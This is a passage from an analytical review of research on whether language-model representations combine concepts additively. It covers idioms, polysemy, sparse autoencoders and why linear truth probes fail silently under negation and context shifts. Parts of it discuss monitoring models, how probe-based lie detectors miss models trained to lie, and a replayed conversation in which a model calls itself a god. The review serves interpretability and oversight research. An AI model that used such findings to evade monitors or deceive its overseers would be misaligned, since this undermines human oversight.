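Decoders sometimes reconstructed sentences more accurately from the fitted sums than from the real vectors. One decoder, trained on full-stop vectors from the middle layer of GPT-OSS, reconstructed 71% of the complex sentences exactly from the real vectors and 96% from the fitted sums. McCoy and colleagues infer that the network contains a noisy version of an ideal code. But the fit starts from the correct words and positions, so it could also be restoring information that the network had partly lost.

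Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, separated role from position. They wrote 2,400 sentences about three pairs of people, such as a doctor and a nurse, in which the person who acted was named first as often as second. In three language models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, linear probes applied at the end of the sentence identified who had acted on whom with 98–99% accuracy. But when the researchers trained the probe on two pairs and tested it on the third, accuracy fell to 28%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

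A role-filler code would explain why the probe doesn't transfer. For the doctor and the nurse, the two sentences differ by (doctor − nurse) ⊗ (agent − patient), where the agent acts and the patient is acted on. For a driver and a passenger, the difference is (driver − passenger) ⊗ (agent − patient). If the linear transformation preserves angles, the dot product of these two differences is

[(doctor − nurse) · (driver − passenger)] × (squared length of agent − patient)

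The probe therefore transfers only if the two pairs of nouns differ in similar ways. If the first factor is negative, the probe will tend to be wrong, which might explain the score below 50%. Dawlah and colleagues attribute that score to the probe's design. A general way to find the agent would be to unbind the agent role and check which noun comes out.

At the noun's own position, the probe did transfer, but with only 59–64% accuracy. A language model reads left to right, and "the doctor treated" and "the doctor was treated" begin with the same words. The vector for a first noun therefore often can't contain its role, however well the network encodes roles.

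The study mainly examined a small part of the representation whose directions correspond to words the model may be about to produce. Gurnee and co-workers proposed using this part to monitor models for that reason. Role was barely readable from it (57–59%), less so than from random subspaces of the same size, but was readable from the rest of the representation (95–98%). A monitor that lists these words could therefore show "model", "user" and "deceive" without showing who plans to deceive whom. However, removing ten of these directions at the noun damaged binding in one of the three models, so this part can matter for binding.

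Comparing whole vectors can also miss roles. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar the representations of different sentences were within each of four language models. The similarity depended on grammatical structure but not on whether the same person was the agent, although people's similarity judgments did depend on who the agent was. Some attention heads still captured the roles regardless of grammatical structure. The interaction between noun and role may account for too little of the variance to affect overall similarity.

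The roles "subject" and "object" are not enough when a sentence has two clauses. With only these roles, "the chef saw the actor and the judge saw the spy" has the same sum as "the chef saw the spy and the judge saw the actor", because the subjects and objects are the same and nothing in the sum links a subject to its own object. The roles would have to identify the clause as well, for example by position or by the nested matrices described above. The 29,645 sentences don't test this, because each has only one subject and one object. They also use only five verbs and a list of occupations, whose meanings hardly change from one sentence to the next, so a single vector for each word could be enough.

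## What happens when a part changes meaning in context?

Every word in "the actor will see the chef" has its usual meaning. But "kick the bucket" means "die", a fake gun isn't a gun, and a bank can hold money or border a river. If each word had one fixed vector, replacing "bucket" with "pail" would change the representation of "kick the bucket" as little as that of "fill the bucket", even though "kick the pail" doesn't mean "die".

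### Idioms and compounds

Guo and colleagues list "hot dog", "give up" and sarcasm such as "Great job, you broke it again" among the cases that addition alone can't capture. Yet in trained language models, such phrases differ only slightly from ordinary phrases in how far their vectors are from the sums of their parts.

*Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* tested this on BERT, GPT-2 and two similar models. The researchers used 823,000 phrases to fit a rule that predicts a phrase's representation from a weighted sum of the representations of its two halves, plus a constant. They applied the rule to idioms, such as "devil's advocate", and to ordinary phrases with the same grammar and similar frequency, such as "baker's town". People had rated how far the meaning of each phrase follows from its words. Across eight kinds of representation, the correlation between these ratings and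 the rule's accuracy ranged from −0.05 to 0.19. When an idiom was paired with an ordinary phrase, the rule was less accurate for the idiom at most 60% of the time.

Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, found something similar for 8,956 compounds such as "bookstore" and "hotdog". The sum of the two word vectors had an average cosine with the compound's vector of 0.85 in embedding models from Google and Mistral, and 0.61 in OpenAI's large embedding model. A fitted linear rule raised the average to 0.92 for Google's model, 0.91 for Mistral's and 0.77 for OpenAI's. The researchers also invented 10,000 compounds, such as "zoodough" and "hemnut". For Mistral's model, the sum predicted the invented compounds about as well as the real ones, with an average cosine of 0.86 compared with 0.85.

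They conclude that additivity comes from the models' architecture, not their training. But they didn't test an untrained network, and the models had presumably learned "zoo" and "dough" in training. A simpler explanation is that a model has little information about a new compound besides its parts. Some real compounds could still depart from the sum, because many others are as transparent as "bookstore" and an average over thousands of words would hide the exceptions.

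High similarity to the sum is also weak evidence that a model has combined the meanings. In *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, Yu and Ettinger (2020) found that phrase representations depended heavily on which words the phrase contained. Once they controlled for shared words, they found little evidence of more nuanced composition.

Models do process idioms differently from ordinary phrases, even if comparing whole vectors hardly reveals it. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.2 1B on unfinished sentences containing 245 idioms, such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". Here, the next word "old" would fit the figurative meaning, and "angry" would fit the literal one. The researchers replaced the output of one attention layer at the idiom's words with its average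 over all the sentences. In layer 1, this lowered the total probability of 20 figurative continuations by 0.30 and raised that of 20 literal ones by 0.16. After layer 4, the replacement had almost no effect.

They also copied the outputs of the early MLP layers and 20 attention heads from the idiom into "He would kick the container because he was so". On average, this raised the figurative score by 0.17 and lowered the literal one by 0.29, though the effect varied widely between idioms. Copying random components changed almost nothing. These early components therefore contribute an interaction term, which depends on the whole phrase. The literal meaning also survives and reaches the final prediction by a more direct route. If the model represents an idiom as its words plus a correction, that would explain why the sum can fit the vector so well and still not capture the meaning.

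### Fake guns and small elephants

Addition can represent "small elephant" correctly, even though a small elephant is still a large animal. Suppose one activation encodes size, with a mouse at 1, a typical animal at 3 and an elephant at 6, and "small" always subtracts 1. A small elephant is then at 5, and a readout that compares it with 3 correctly classifies it as a large animal.

"Fake" is harder to represent with a fixed vector because what it removes depends on the noun. A fake gun can't shoot, but a fake leg can still support someone walking. A fixed vector could lower the score for every category at once, so that a fake gun no longer counts as a gun or a fake flower as a flower, but even the category can depend on the situation. In an example from *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (2024), a language model judged that the fake leg an amputee received from a hospital was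 probably a leg, but that a nineteenth-century one made of wood and leather probably wasn't. Most earlier computational work on combining adjectives with nouns doesn't discuss adjectives like "fake", according to *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025).

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, tested 12 older models with up to 14 billion parameters on three kinds of inference. For example, the arrest of an alleged thief doesn't imply the arrest of a thief, a small elephant isn't a small animal, and a turncoat isn't a coat although a trenchcoat is. For the first two kinds, linear probes on the models' representations predicted the right answer better than chance and were most accurate in the middle layers. The models' own answers were much less reliable, and larger or instruction-tuned versions often did worse.

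Part of this gap probably comes from the question format. On the "small elephant" test, five of the 12 models had an F1 score of exactly 33.33%. A model that always gives the same answer would get this score if the two answers were equally common.

The probes' success isn't evidence of an interaction either. A probe can answer the first kind of question by detecting "alleged", whatever the noun. In the elephant example, the inference fails only if the adjective is one like "small" and the question moves to a broader category, and a linear readout of a sum can detect when both conditions hold. A better test would use adjectives whose effect reverses with the noun, because no linear readout of a sum can get all four combinations of two such adjectives and two nouns right. For example, unpredictable plots and predictable brakes are good, while predictable plots and unpredictable brakes are bad.

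### One word with several senses

A fixed vector for "bank" has to serve all of its senses. On the account that *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) summarises, it is approximately their average, weighted by how often each sense occurs:

bank = p₁ · bank(money) + p₂ · bank(river) + …

If nine in ten uses of "bank" concern money, the vector for "bank" is mostly about finance, even in "river bank". The vector for "river" could cancel the financial meaning, but it would also cancel it in "the bank paid for the river crossing", where "bank" means a financial institution.

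Language models start from such a fixed vector and change it at every layer. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) tracked ambiguous words through three models, the largest being Qwen2.5-32B. A word's representations in different contexts were most distinct in the middle layers and partly converged again in the late layers, where the models' predictions differed most. Someone who compared only final-layer vectors could therefore wrongly conclude that a model barely distinguishes the senses. For this reason, *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) reports how well the senses separate at every layer.

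The representation of "bank" can differ between the two contexts even if "bank" doesn't interact with them. If attention simply added some of "river" to whatever word came next, both "bank" and "path" would change. To isolate the interaction, one would have to subtract the change that the same contexts cause in an unambiguous word such as "path".

### The dilemma for sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each representation as a sum of dictionary vectors, so it has to treat a phrase either as one part or as several. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) use "Starbucks" as an example in *PolySAE*. If the dictionary has a separate entry for the company, nothing connects that entry to the ones for "star" and "coffee". If the dictionary has only those two entries, the autoencoder can't distinguish a text about Starbucks from one that mentions a star and coffee.

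*Adaptive Joint Learning of Compositional and Non-Compositional Phrase Embeddings* (2016) notes that learning a separate vector for each phrase works badly for rare phrases, while computing the vector from the phrase's words works badly for idioms. It therefore combines the two methods according to how far each phrase's meaning follows from its words.

A large dictionary can also contain all three entries, with the one for "Starbucks" supplying whatever "star" and "coffee" leave out. This again relies on adding combined concepts. Koromilas and colleagues accept that it can reconstruct the activations well, but they object that the dictionary wouldn't show how the three entries are related. "Starbucks" is an odd example because the company took its name from a character in *Moby-Dick*, whereas "administrators", another of their examples, is built from its parts.

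In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionaries separate the senses of a word. They used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half of the pairs, the word has a different sense in each sentence, such as the space that astronauts walk in and the space between someone's teeth. For each pair, they checked whether the same dictionary entry was the most active at that word in both sentences. Two newer types of autoencoder, designed to give lower error for the same number of active entries, did worse than the standard type. Larger dictionaries did better, but only up to a certain size.

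Low reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee that the entries match the senses. But an entry active for both senses could represent the word itself, so it isn't necessarily a failure. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) similarly argues that measures of superposition can count a shared word as shared storage.

### How PolySAE adds interactions

PolySAE keeps the usual encoder. Each of its 16,384 dictionary entries gets a strength z, which is a weighted sum of the activations plus an offset, with negative values set to zero. In the basic version, only the 64 largest strengths are kept. The decoder, which rebuilds the activations, is new. With two active entries, it computes

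b + z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₁z₂c₁₂

plus some further terms. Here b is a constant, a₁ and a₂ are the ordinary dictionary vectors, and c₁₂ is an interaction vector that matters only when both entries are active. Cubic terms do the same for three entries.

There are about 134 million possible pairs, too many for each to have its own interaction vector. PolySAE instead gives each entry a short list of numbers, 64 of them in the version for GPT-2. It multiplies each entry's list by the entry's strength, adds up the lists and squares each total. For one position in the list, with numbers u₁ and u₂, this gives

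(u₁z₁ + u₂z₂)² = u₁²z₁² + 2u₁u₂z₁z₂ + u₂²z₂²

The middle term is the interaction. The outer terms, u₁²z₁² and u₂²z₂², let the contribution of a single entry grow faster or slower than its strength. A matrix then converts the 64 squares into a vector of activations, so all the pairwise interaction vectors lie in the same 64 dimensions, and the numbers that determine how "star" interacts with "coffee" also determine how it interacts with everything else. With this low-rank restriction, the interactions add only about 3% to the number of parameters. Such a shared rule seems better suited to regular combinations, such as a stem and a suffix, than to idioms, which are exceptions almost by definition.

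PolySAE doesn't really avoid the dilemma. Its decoder receives only how strongly each entry is active, so if "Starbucks" and a mention of a star and coffee activate the same two entries equally, it produces the same output for both. Its outputs can differ only if the strengths differ, and then an ordinary autoencoder's could too.

### What the extra terms establish

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with three types of ordinary autoencoder on each of four language models. They evaluated the dictionaries by choosing one entry for each label and using its strength to classify texts. The F1 scores below are averages over the three types and six classification tasks.

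| Language model | F1, ordinary | F1, PolySAE | PolySAE's error was higher in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 66.2% | 77.9% | 2 of 3 types |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8% | 76.3% | 2 of 3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3% | 76.8% | 1 of 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.5% | 67.8% | 2 of 3 |

The average gain is about 8 percentage points, but it shrinks from 11.7 points on the smallest model to 3.3 on the largest.

Reconstruction error was about the same with PolySAE as with an ordinary autoencoder, and slightly higher in seven of the 12 comparisons. The extra terms could have been set to zero, so training did not make them useful for reducing the error much. The language models also predicted text about as well with either kind of autoencoder when its reconstructions replaced the real activations. PolySAE could therefore add little to the ordinary sums, but the networks might still have interactions that it can't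 represent, or that account for too little variance to affect these averages.

The gain in F1 is evidence that individual entries match the labels better. But the tasks were identifying things like the topic of a news story, the sentiment of a review or the language of a text, and none required telling a compound from its parts. The largest single improvement, from 66% to 95%, was in recognising languages. If the classifier can use five entries instead of one, PolySAE's average lead shrinks from 8.3 points to about 5.5, and PolySAE is 7 points behind in one of the comparisons on Gemma.

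Koromilas and colleagues suggest that the interaction terms absorb variation between contexts, which leaves the individual entries cleaner. However, PolySAE also keeps the columns of its shared matrix at right angles, and this constraint alone raised F1 by 2.9 points on GPT-2. They didn't test an autoencoder with the constraint but without the polynomial terms, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from interactions.

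The evidence that PolySAE's interactions capture composition is mainly a correlation. In PolySAE, the strength of a pair's interaction was almost unrelated to how often the two entries were active together (r = 0.06), while in an ordinary autoencoder, the covariance of two entries' strengths was closely related to this frequency (r = 0.82). These numbers aren't comparable, because covariance measures how the entries vary together and so tends to follow how often they are active together. Interaction strength is calculated from the decoder's weights, and random weights would also give a correlation near zero. The low correlation shows that the interactions aren't just a list of common pairs, but they could still be arbitrary.

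The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini rate 70,000 interacting pairs on how well sentences in which both entries were active matched the concept the pair suggests, and 12% scored above 0.9 out of 1. If the entries for "surgery" and "transgender" are both active, the sentence may well be about gender surgery whether or not the decoder has learned an interaction. The paper gives no ratings for pairs with weak interactions, which would be the natural comparison.

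In the last experiment, they steered GPT-2 towards 27 compounds. For example, they added the vectors for "Canada" and "oil" to its activations to make it mention the Keystone pipeline. This improved the rank of the intended word in 71% of 324 tests, and PolySAE's vectors did better than an ordinary autoencoder's for 21 of the compounds. But they added a₁ + a₂ without the interaction vector, so the result is, if anything, evidence that a sum of the parts is often enough to evoke the compound.

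*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) measures the contribution of interactions more directly. Claflin trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second model to predict the autoencoder's errors from the strengths of its entries. The second model reduced the error by 23%, but most of that correction was still additive, with linear terms accounting for 95.5% of it and nonlinear terms for 4.5%.

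Training both models together reduced the error by 41%. It also reduced the distortion of the language model's predictions by 51.9%, but the linear terms alone reduced it by 50.9%. Claflin found that one nonlinear feature affected formal and emotional words non-additively (p = 0.027), but the effect was tiny, and Claflin had picked this feature from 7,500 because it responded to formality and emotion.

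### Directions that change during a conversation

The direction that represents a concept, even one like "true", can change in longer texts. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", each followed by "yes" or "no". They trained a linear probe to tell factual answers from false ones, then measured its margin, the factual answer's score minus the false answer's score.

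The margin between the two scores reversed after the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of false answers. If the conversation and the answer contributed additively, the conversation would have raised or lowered both scores equally and left the margin unchanged. The reversal is the exclusive-or from the section on negation, with the instruction in place of "not".

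The researchers then included opposite-day examples in the probe's training, to find a direction that would still work under the instruction. They tested it on existing conversations that they replayed to the model as if it had taken part. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but reversed for questions about the conversation's topic. The model's accuracy also fell, from 78% to 0% on the chakra questions and from 99% to 95% on general questions.

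Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role. When they had it argue both sides of a debate about whether it was conscious, the margin swung back and forth as it switched sides. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, perhaps because they were explicitly fiction.

A different choice of parts might therefore restore additivity, as it did for the Othello network. If the direction represents "what the current speaker would say is true", it may have kept the same meaning throughout. That would also explain why the science questions hardly changed, since a speaker who believes in chakras can still know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum. But the researchers tested only a few conversations, and the effect was somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4B version.

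Other work has found that context can reorganise the representations of ordinary words. *Representations in Motion* (2026) cites a study by Park and co-workers in which a model's representations of concepts gradually took on a structure specified by the context. As Lampinen and colleagues describe it, the model read the steps of a random walk on a grid, and its representations came to reflect the grid. This is also a problem for sparse autoencoders, because researchers usually assume that a dictionary entry means the same thing throughout a text. An entry labelled using short passages could mean something different late in a long conversation.

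## Do linear probes fail without warning?

Researchers usually test a linear probe on labelled examples that they set aside before training. These examples come from the same collection as the training examples, so a probe can classify 99% of them correctly and still fail on kinds of input that the collection lacks. If no statement in the collection contains "not", for example, the test provides no evidence about how the probe classifies statements that do.

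A probe fails silently if it is accurate on held-out examples from its training conditions but gives confident wrong answers when some other part of the input changes. "Confident" means the scores are well away from the dividing line, like those of ordinary examples the probe classifies correctly, so someone using the probe to monitor a language model would see nothing unusual.

### How an interaction gets into a probe

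Suppose a researcher wants a probe for a concept a, and b is some other concept that the network also represents. Let a be 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and likewise for b. We can write the representations of the four combinations exactly as

h = constant + a·v_a + b·v_b + x·v_xor

where x is 1 if exactly one of the two concepts is present and −1 otherwise. The vector v_xor is the interaction term I from the first section divided by −4, so it is zero if the representations are additive. If it is not zero, the network also encodes the exclusive-or of a and b.

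When b is absent from all the training examples, x always equals a. Adding a to an input then changes its representation by 2(v_a + v_xor), and we can't tell from the examples how much of this change comes from each vector. A widest-margin probe points along their sum, so we can take its weights to be v_a + v_xor, with the dividing line halfway between the examples with a and those without it. If the three vectors are at right angles to each other, every training example is on the correct side of the line, with a score of size |v_a|² + |v_xor|².

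When b is present, x equals −a, so v_xor now counts against the right answer. The score in favour of the right answer becomes

|v_a|² − |v_xor|²

which is negative if v_xor is longer than v_a. With |v_a| = 1, the scores are:

| Length of v_xor | Score without b (training) | Score with b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 1.2 | 2.44 | −0.44 |
| 2 | 5 | −3 |

An interaction of 0.5 lowers the probe's confidence but not its accuracy. At 1.2, the probe misclassifies every input with b and no others. A stronger interaction also makes the training scores larger, so the probes that look most confident in training can be the ones that fail worst. The scores shrink when b appears, and a drop in size from 2.44 to 0.44 could serve as a warning, but in the last row the wrong scores are still 60% as large as the training scores.

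The ranking of inputs does not depend on whether the vectors are at right angles. The dot product of v_a + v_xor and v_a − v_xor is |v_a|² − |v_xor|² whatever the angle between v_a and v_xor. Among inputs with b, those with a therefore score higher than those without it only if v_a is longer than v_xor. If v_b is not at right angles to the probe, adding b shifts all the scores by the same amount, which can move every input to the same side of the decision boundary.

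This argument holds even if a and b are unrelated. If every training example is about geography, b could be "is about geography". With 20 concepts, there are 190 pairs that could interact and over a million groups of other sizes, so a researcher can't vary everything.

### Are interactions too weak to matter?

If v_a and v_xor were usually about the same length, any change from the training conditions would reduce a probe to guessing. Linear probes often do much better than that on new topics and new kinds of text, so v_xor is probably the shorter vector in most cases. This is also what we would expect from how networks learn, because representing common, useful concepts clearly helps a network far more than representing the exclusive-or of two unrelated concepts, which may be only a by-product of other computations.

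For example, linear probes can tell from LLaMA-2-13B's activations whether a statement either begins with "Alice:" instead of "Bob:" or contains "not", but not both. This exclusive-or has no obvious use to the model. Chance does not explain it well either, because probes can no longer read it after the model's weights are randomly shuffled. Still, a truth probe trained only on statements beginning with "Alice:" also works on those beginning with "Bob:", so any interaction between truth and the name must be fairly weak.

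Weak interactions can add up, though. Suppose a has length 1 and interacts with ten other concepts, all constant in training and each with a v_xor of length 0.5. If all these vectors are at right angles, the training score is 1 + 10 × 0.25 = 3.5. Changing one of the ten concepts switches the sign of its 0.25 contribution, which lowers the score by only 0.5, so no single change would reveal a serious problem. The probe still works after six changes, but it is reduced to guessing after seven and is wrong after eight.

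The reply also depends on the exclusive-or being useless to the network. Some are very useful, and truth is the best-known case.

### Truth probes and "not"

As explained in the section on negation, the truth of a statement is the exclusive-or of whether the fact holds and whether the sentence contains "not". Say that a city and a country match if the city is in the country. Then whether they match is also the exclusive-or of whether the statement is true and whether it contains "not". For example, "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both contain a match, but only the first is true.

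A probe trained only on statements without "not" learns v_truth + v_match, because truth and match always agree in those statements. In negated statements they are always opposite. The network has to compute the match to work out whether a negated statement is true. If anything, we should expect v_match to be the longer vector until the network has taken the "not" into account.

Levinstein and Herrmann reported this kind of failure early, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They tested two existing methods of reading a model's beliefs from its activations and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. The model was LLaMA 30b, according to their summary, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. *Truth is Universal* (2024) describes the result as classifiers trained on true and false affirmative statements failing to generalise to negated ones. It proposes that truth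 occupies two dimensions. True statements score higher than false ones along the first direction, which is the same as v_truth, whether or not they contain "not". Along the second, the polarity direction, which is the same as v_match, true statements score higher than false ones when affirmative and lower when negated.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) tested truth directions in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. It scored each direction by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. A direction estimated from affirmative statements scored 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, which means it ranked false negated statements above true ones about 92% of the time. A direction estimated from both kinds of statement scored 0.954 on the negated ones.

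The difference between true and false affirmative statements had a cosine of −0.415 with the corresponding difference for negated statements. If the two differences are equally long, v_match must be about 1.6 times as long as v_truth, which is well within the range where the formula predicts reversal. Vicidomini chose the layer using only affirmative statements, a common method that could not have revealed the problem.

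### Do better models solve the problem?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the fault lies in the language models and not in the probes. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics, such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and tested them on the negated versions. The number of topics on which the probes succeeded rose with the models' general ability:

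| Model | Topics on which probes succeeded |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

However, a probe counted as successful if its AUROC was above 0.5. A probe that ranks the true statement higher 51% of the time would pass but be useless as a truth detector. Passing shows only that v_truth is longer than v_match.

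The choice of layer may also explain part of the trend. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on other affirmative statements. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. By the middle layers, the probes ranked both kinds correctly.

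They also measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% and the general truth direction about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more than the polarity direction. Since variance is proportional to squared length, the formula predicts wrong answers at layer 7, chance accuracy at layer 12 and right answers later, which fits the probes' behaviour. It also predicts that the scores behind the wrong answers at layer 7 would be more than half as large as the training scores, so the failure would be hard to notice from the scores alone.

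Bao and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, where true and false statements were most clearly separated overall. If this model combines the fact with the "not" at about the same depth as its instruction-tuned version does, layer 12 is in the middle of that transition, and a probe at a later layer might have succeeded on all six topics. Their results therefore don't show how much of the improvement comes from ability and how much from the depth at which each model combines the two.

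Depth isn't the whole explanation either. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained probes two-thirds of the way through two base models, which have learned only to predict text, and through versions of them fine-tuned on example conversations. The prompt asked whether a statement was true or false. Laubrock measured performance by d′, which is 0 for guessing, negative when the ranking is reversed, and at most 4.54 on this dataset.

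| Performance on negated statements (d′) | OLMo 2 7B | Apertus 1.5 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on simple statements, base model | −1.28 | −1.43 |
| The same after fine-tuning | +0.69 | +3.05 |
| Probe trained on negated statements, base model | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Base model's own answers | +0.80 | −0.88 |
| Fine-tuned model's own answers | +3.36 | +4.54 |

After fine-tuning, the AUROC of probes trained on simple statements rose from about 0.18 to 0.69 in OLMo 2 and from 0.16 to 0.98 in Apertus. Laubrock retrained the probe for each version of the model, so an outdated probe can't explain the change. Fine-tuning did not supply the missing information, because a probe trained on negated statements could already separate the true ones from the false ones perfectly in the base models. It seems instead to have changed the balance between truth and match, so that training on simple statements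 produced a more useful direction.

This partly supports Bao and colleagues. No kind of probe can separate truth from match if the two always agree in the training data, and their four kinds of probe differed negligibly in the more capable models. But the language models did have a consistent truth direction. Even Qwen2.5-1.5B had one that worked reasonably well for negated statements, and finding it only required including examples with "not" in the training data.

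By the formula, including both kinds in equal numbers cancels the contributions of v_match, so the probe points along v_truth. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) had already reported that training on statements together with their opposites improved generalisation. *Social Priors* (2026) used the same remedy on Qwen3-32B, combining statements about cities and Spanish–English translations with their negations. The resulting direction had an AUROC of 1.0 within the affirmative statements and within the negated ones.

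Poulis and colleagues tested a change other than negation by putting the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement. For simple factual statements, the direction of the probe trained with this question was almost at right angles to that of the probe trained without it. Probes trained on bare statements also became much less accurate in some layers when the question was present. Random words before the statement changed the directions too, though less, so part of the effect comes from having any extra text.

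A larger change of this kind affects lie detectors. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four detectors, two of them based on probes, on 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When prompts induced the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. But the detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. An interaction between lying and its cause could produce this drop, but training a model to lie could also change its representations in other ways. Either way, the improvement with capability on prompted lies was a poor guide to how well these detectors would work on models trained to lie.

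### "And", "or" and "exactly two"

Joining two statements with "and" or "or" should be easier for a truth probe to handle than adding "not", because a sum can rank the results correctly. Suppose a compound statement's score is the number of its halves that are true. True "and" statements score 2 and false ones score 0 or 1, while true "or" statements score 1 or 2 and false ones score 0. Every true statement therefore scores higher than every false one of the same kind, without any interaction between the halves.

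However, the threshold should be between 1 and 2 for "and" but between 0 and 1 for "or". A probe with a single fixed threshold will misclassify the half-true statements of one kind, no matter how well it ranks them. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it would be a perfect 1 in both cases.

Bao and colleagues tried this in Llama-3.1-8B with probes trained on simple statements, affirmative and negated. All the probes ranked compound statements better than chance. The probes did better with "and" than with "or" on three topics, which Bao and colleagues suggest may be because "or" is harder for the model to interpret. They again measured AUROC and counted anything above 0.5 as success, so the results don't show whether one dividing line would have worked for both.

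Counting is harder. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Such a statement is false if too few or too many of the cities are in Germany. If each German city added to the score, the true statements would score in the middle, and no single cutoff could separate them from the false ones. The truth depends on an interaction between the stated number and the actual one.

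A probe trained on these five-city statements had an AUROC of 0.82. One trained on lists of two cities was almost perfect on its own task but scored only 0.57 on the five-city statements. With two cities, "exactly 2" means that both are in the country, so the model can treat the statement like one with "and". The drop appeared as soon as the list had three cities. Poulis and colleagues did not test whether the model itself could answer these questions, so the weaker results may partly come from the model's difficulty with counting. Even so, anyone who took the near-perfect score on two-city lists as evidence of a general truth direction would be misled.

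### Failure when the sum is exact

As the section on training showed, a probe can fail on a new combination even when concepts add exactly, if their vectors are not at right angles. Superposition makes such overlap unavoidable. Suppose a network stores three concepts in two activations:

- sarcasm: (1, 0)
- politics: (0, 1)
- sport: (−0.8, −0.6)

We train a probe for sarcasm on five kinds of text. Sarcastic texts are at (1, 0) if they have no particular topic and (1, 1) if they are about politics. Texts that are not sarcastic are at (0, 0) if they have no particular topic, (0, 1) if they are about politics and (−0.8, −0.6) if they are about sport. The widest-margin probe puts its dividing line where the first coordinate is 0.5 and classifies all five correctly.

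A sarcastic text about sport is at (1, 0) + (−0.8, −0.6) = (0.2, −0.6). Its first number is below 0.5, so the probe classifies it as not sarcastic. The score isn't unusual, because ordinary texts without sarcasm have a first number of 0. The error comes from the overlap between the vectors for sport and sarcasm, not from an interaction, since sarcasm adds (1, 0) to every text. If sport had a third activation of its own, the same training examples would give a probe that worked on all six combinations.

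A linear probe can classify all six combinations correctly from the two-dimensional representation if it subtracts 0.4 times the second number from the first and sets the threshold at 0.22. But the probe could classify its training examples without the second number. In a more crowded representation, there may be no linear probe that works on every combination, as in the first section's example of two concepts sharing one activation.

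Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested linear probes on artificial data in which every representation was an exact sum of a few concept vectors, each multiplied by a strength between 0 and 1. The task was to tell whether the first concept's strength was above one half. In training, this concept occurred only with others from the first half of the list of concepts, and in the test only with concepts from the second half. Guessing would be right 50% of the time in the test.

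| Method | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | about 83% |
| Sparse coding with learned concept vectors | about 92% |
| Sparse coding with the true concept vectors | about 97% |

For each input, sparse coding searches for the sum of a few concept vectors that best explains it. This search is nonlinear, so it can account for which other concepts are present. Sparse coding was highly accurate when given the true vectors, which shows that the representations still contained the information that the linear probe missed.

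The middle result holds for up to about 500 concepts. With many more, the method could not learn the concept vectors accurately and did worse than the linear probe. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over probes at any size. In the abstract of the published conference paper, Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder's fixed encoder and report that searching separately for each input helps substantially, even with the autoencoder's own dictionary. In a later version, they instead attribute it to the dictionary and report that changing the search does not close the gap. They conclude in both versions that linear probes are not enough.

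How often this happens in language models is unclear. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use the bounds of Garg and colleagues from the first section to calculate that with a million possible concepts, 100 of which occur at once, nonlinear decoding needs about 920 dimensions and linear decoding about 20,000. A typical language model has around 4,000. The two estimates are rough because they leave out the constants in the bounds, and nobody knows how many concepts a model represents at once.

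They did not test new combinations of concepts on real models because they knew of no public benchmark that withholds some combinations from the training data. On eight ordinary text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8% and linear probes 95.6%. This small difference is consistent with their argument that probes have trouble mainly on combinations missing from the training data, but it isn't evidence that real probes have this problem.

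### Checks that would have exposed these failures

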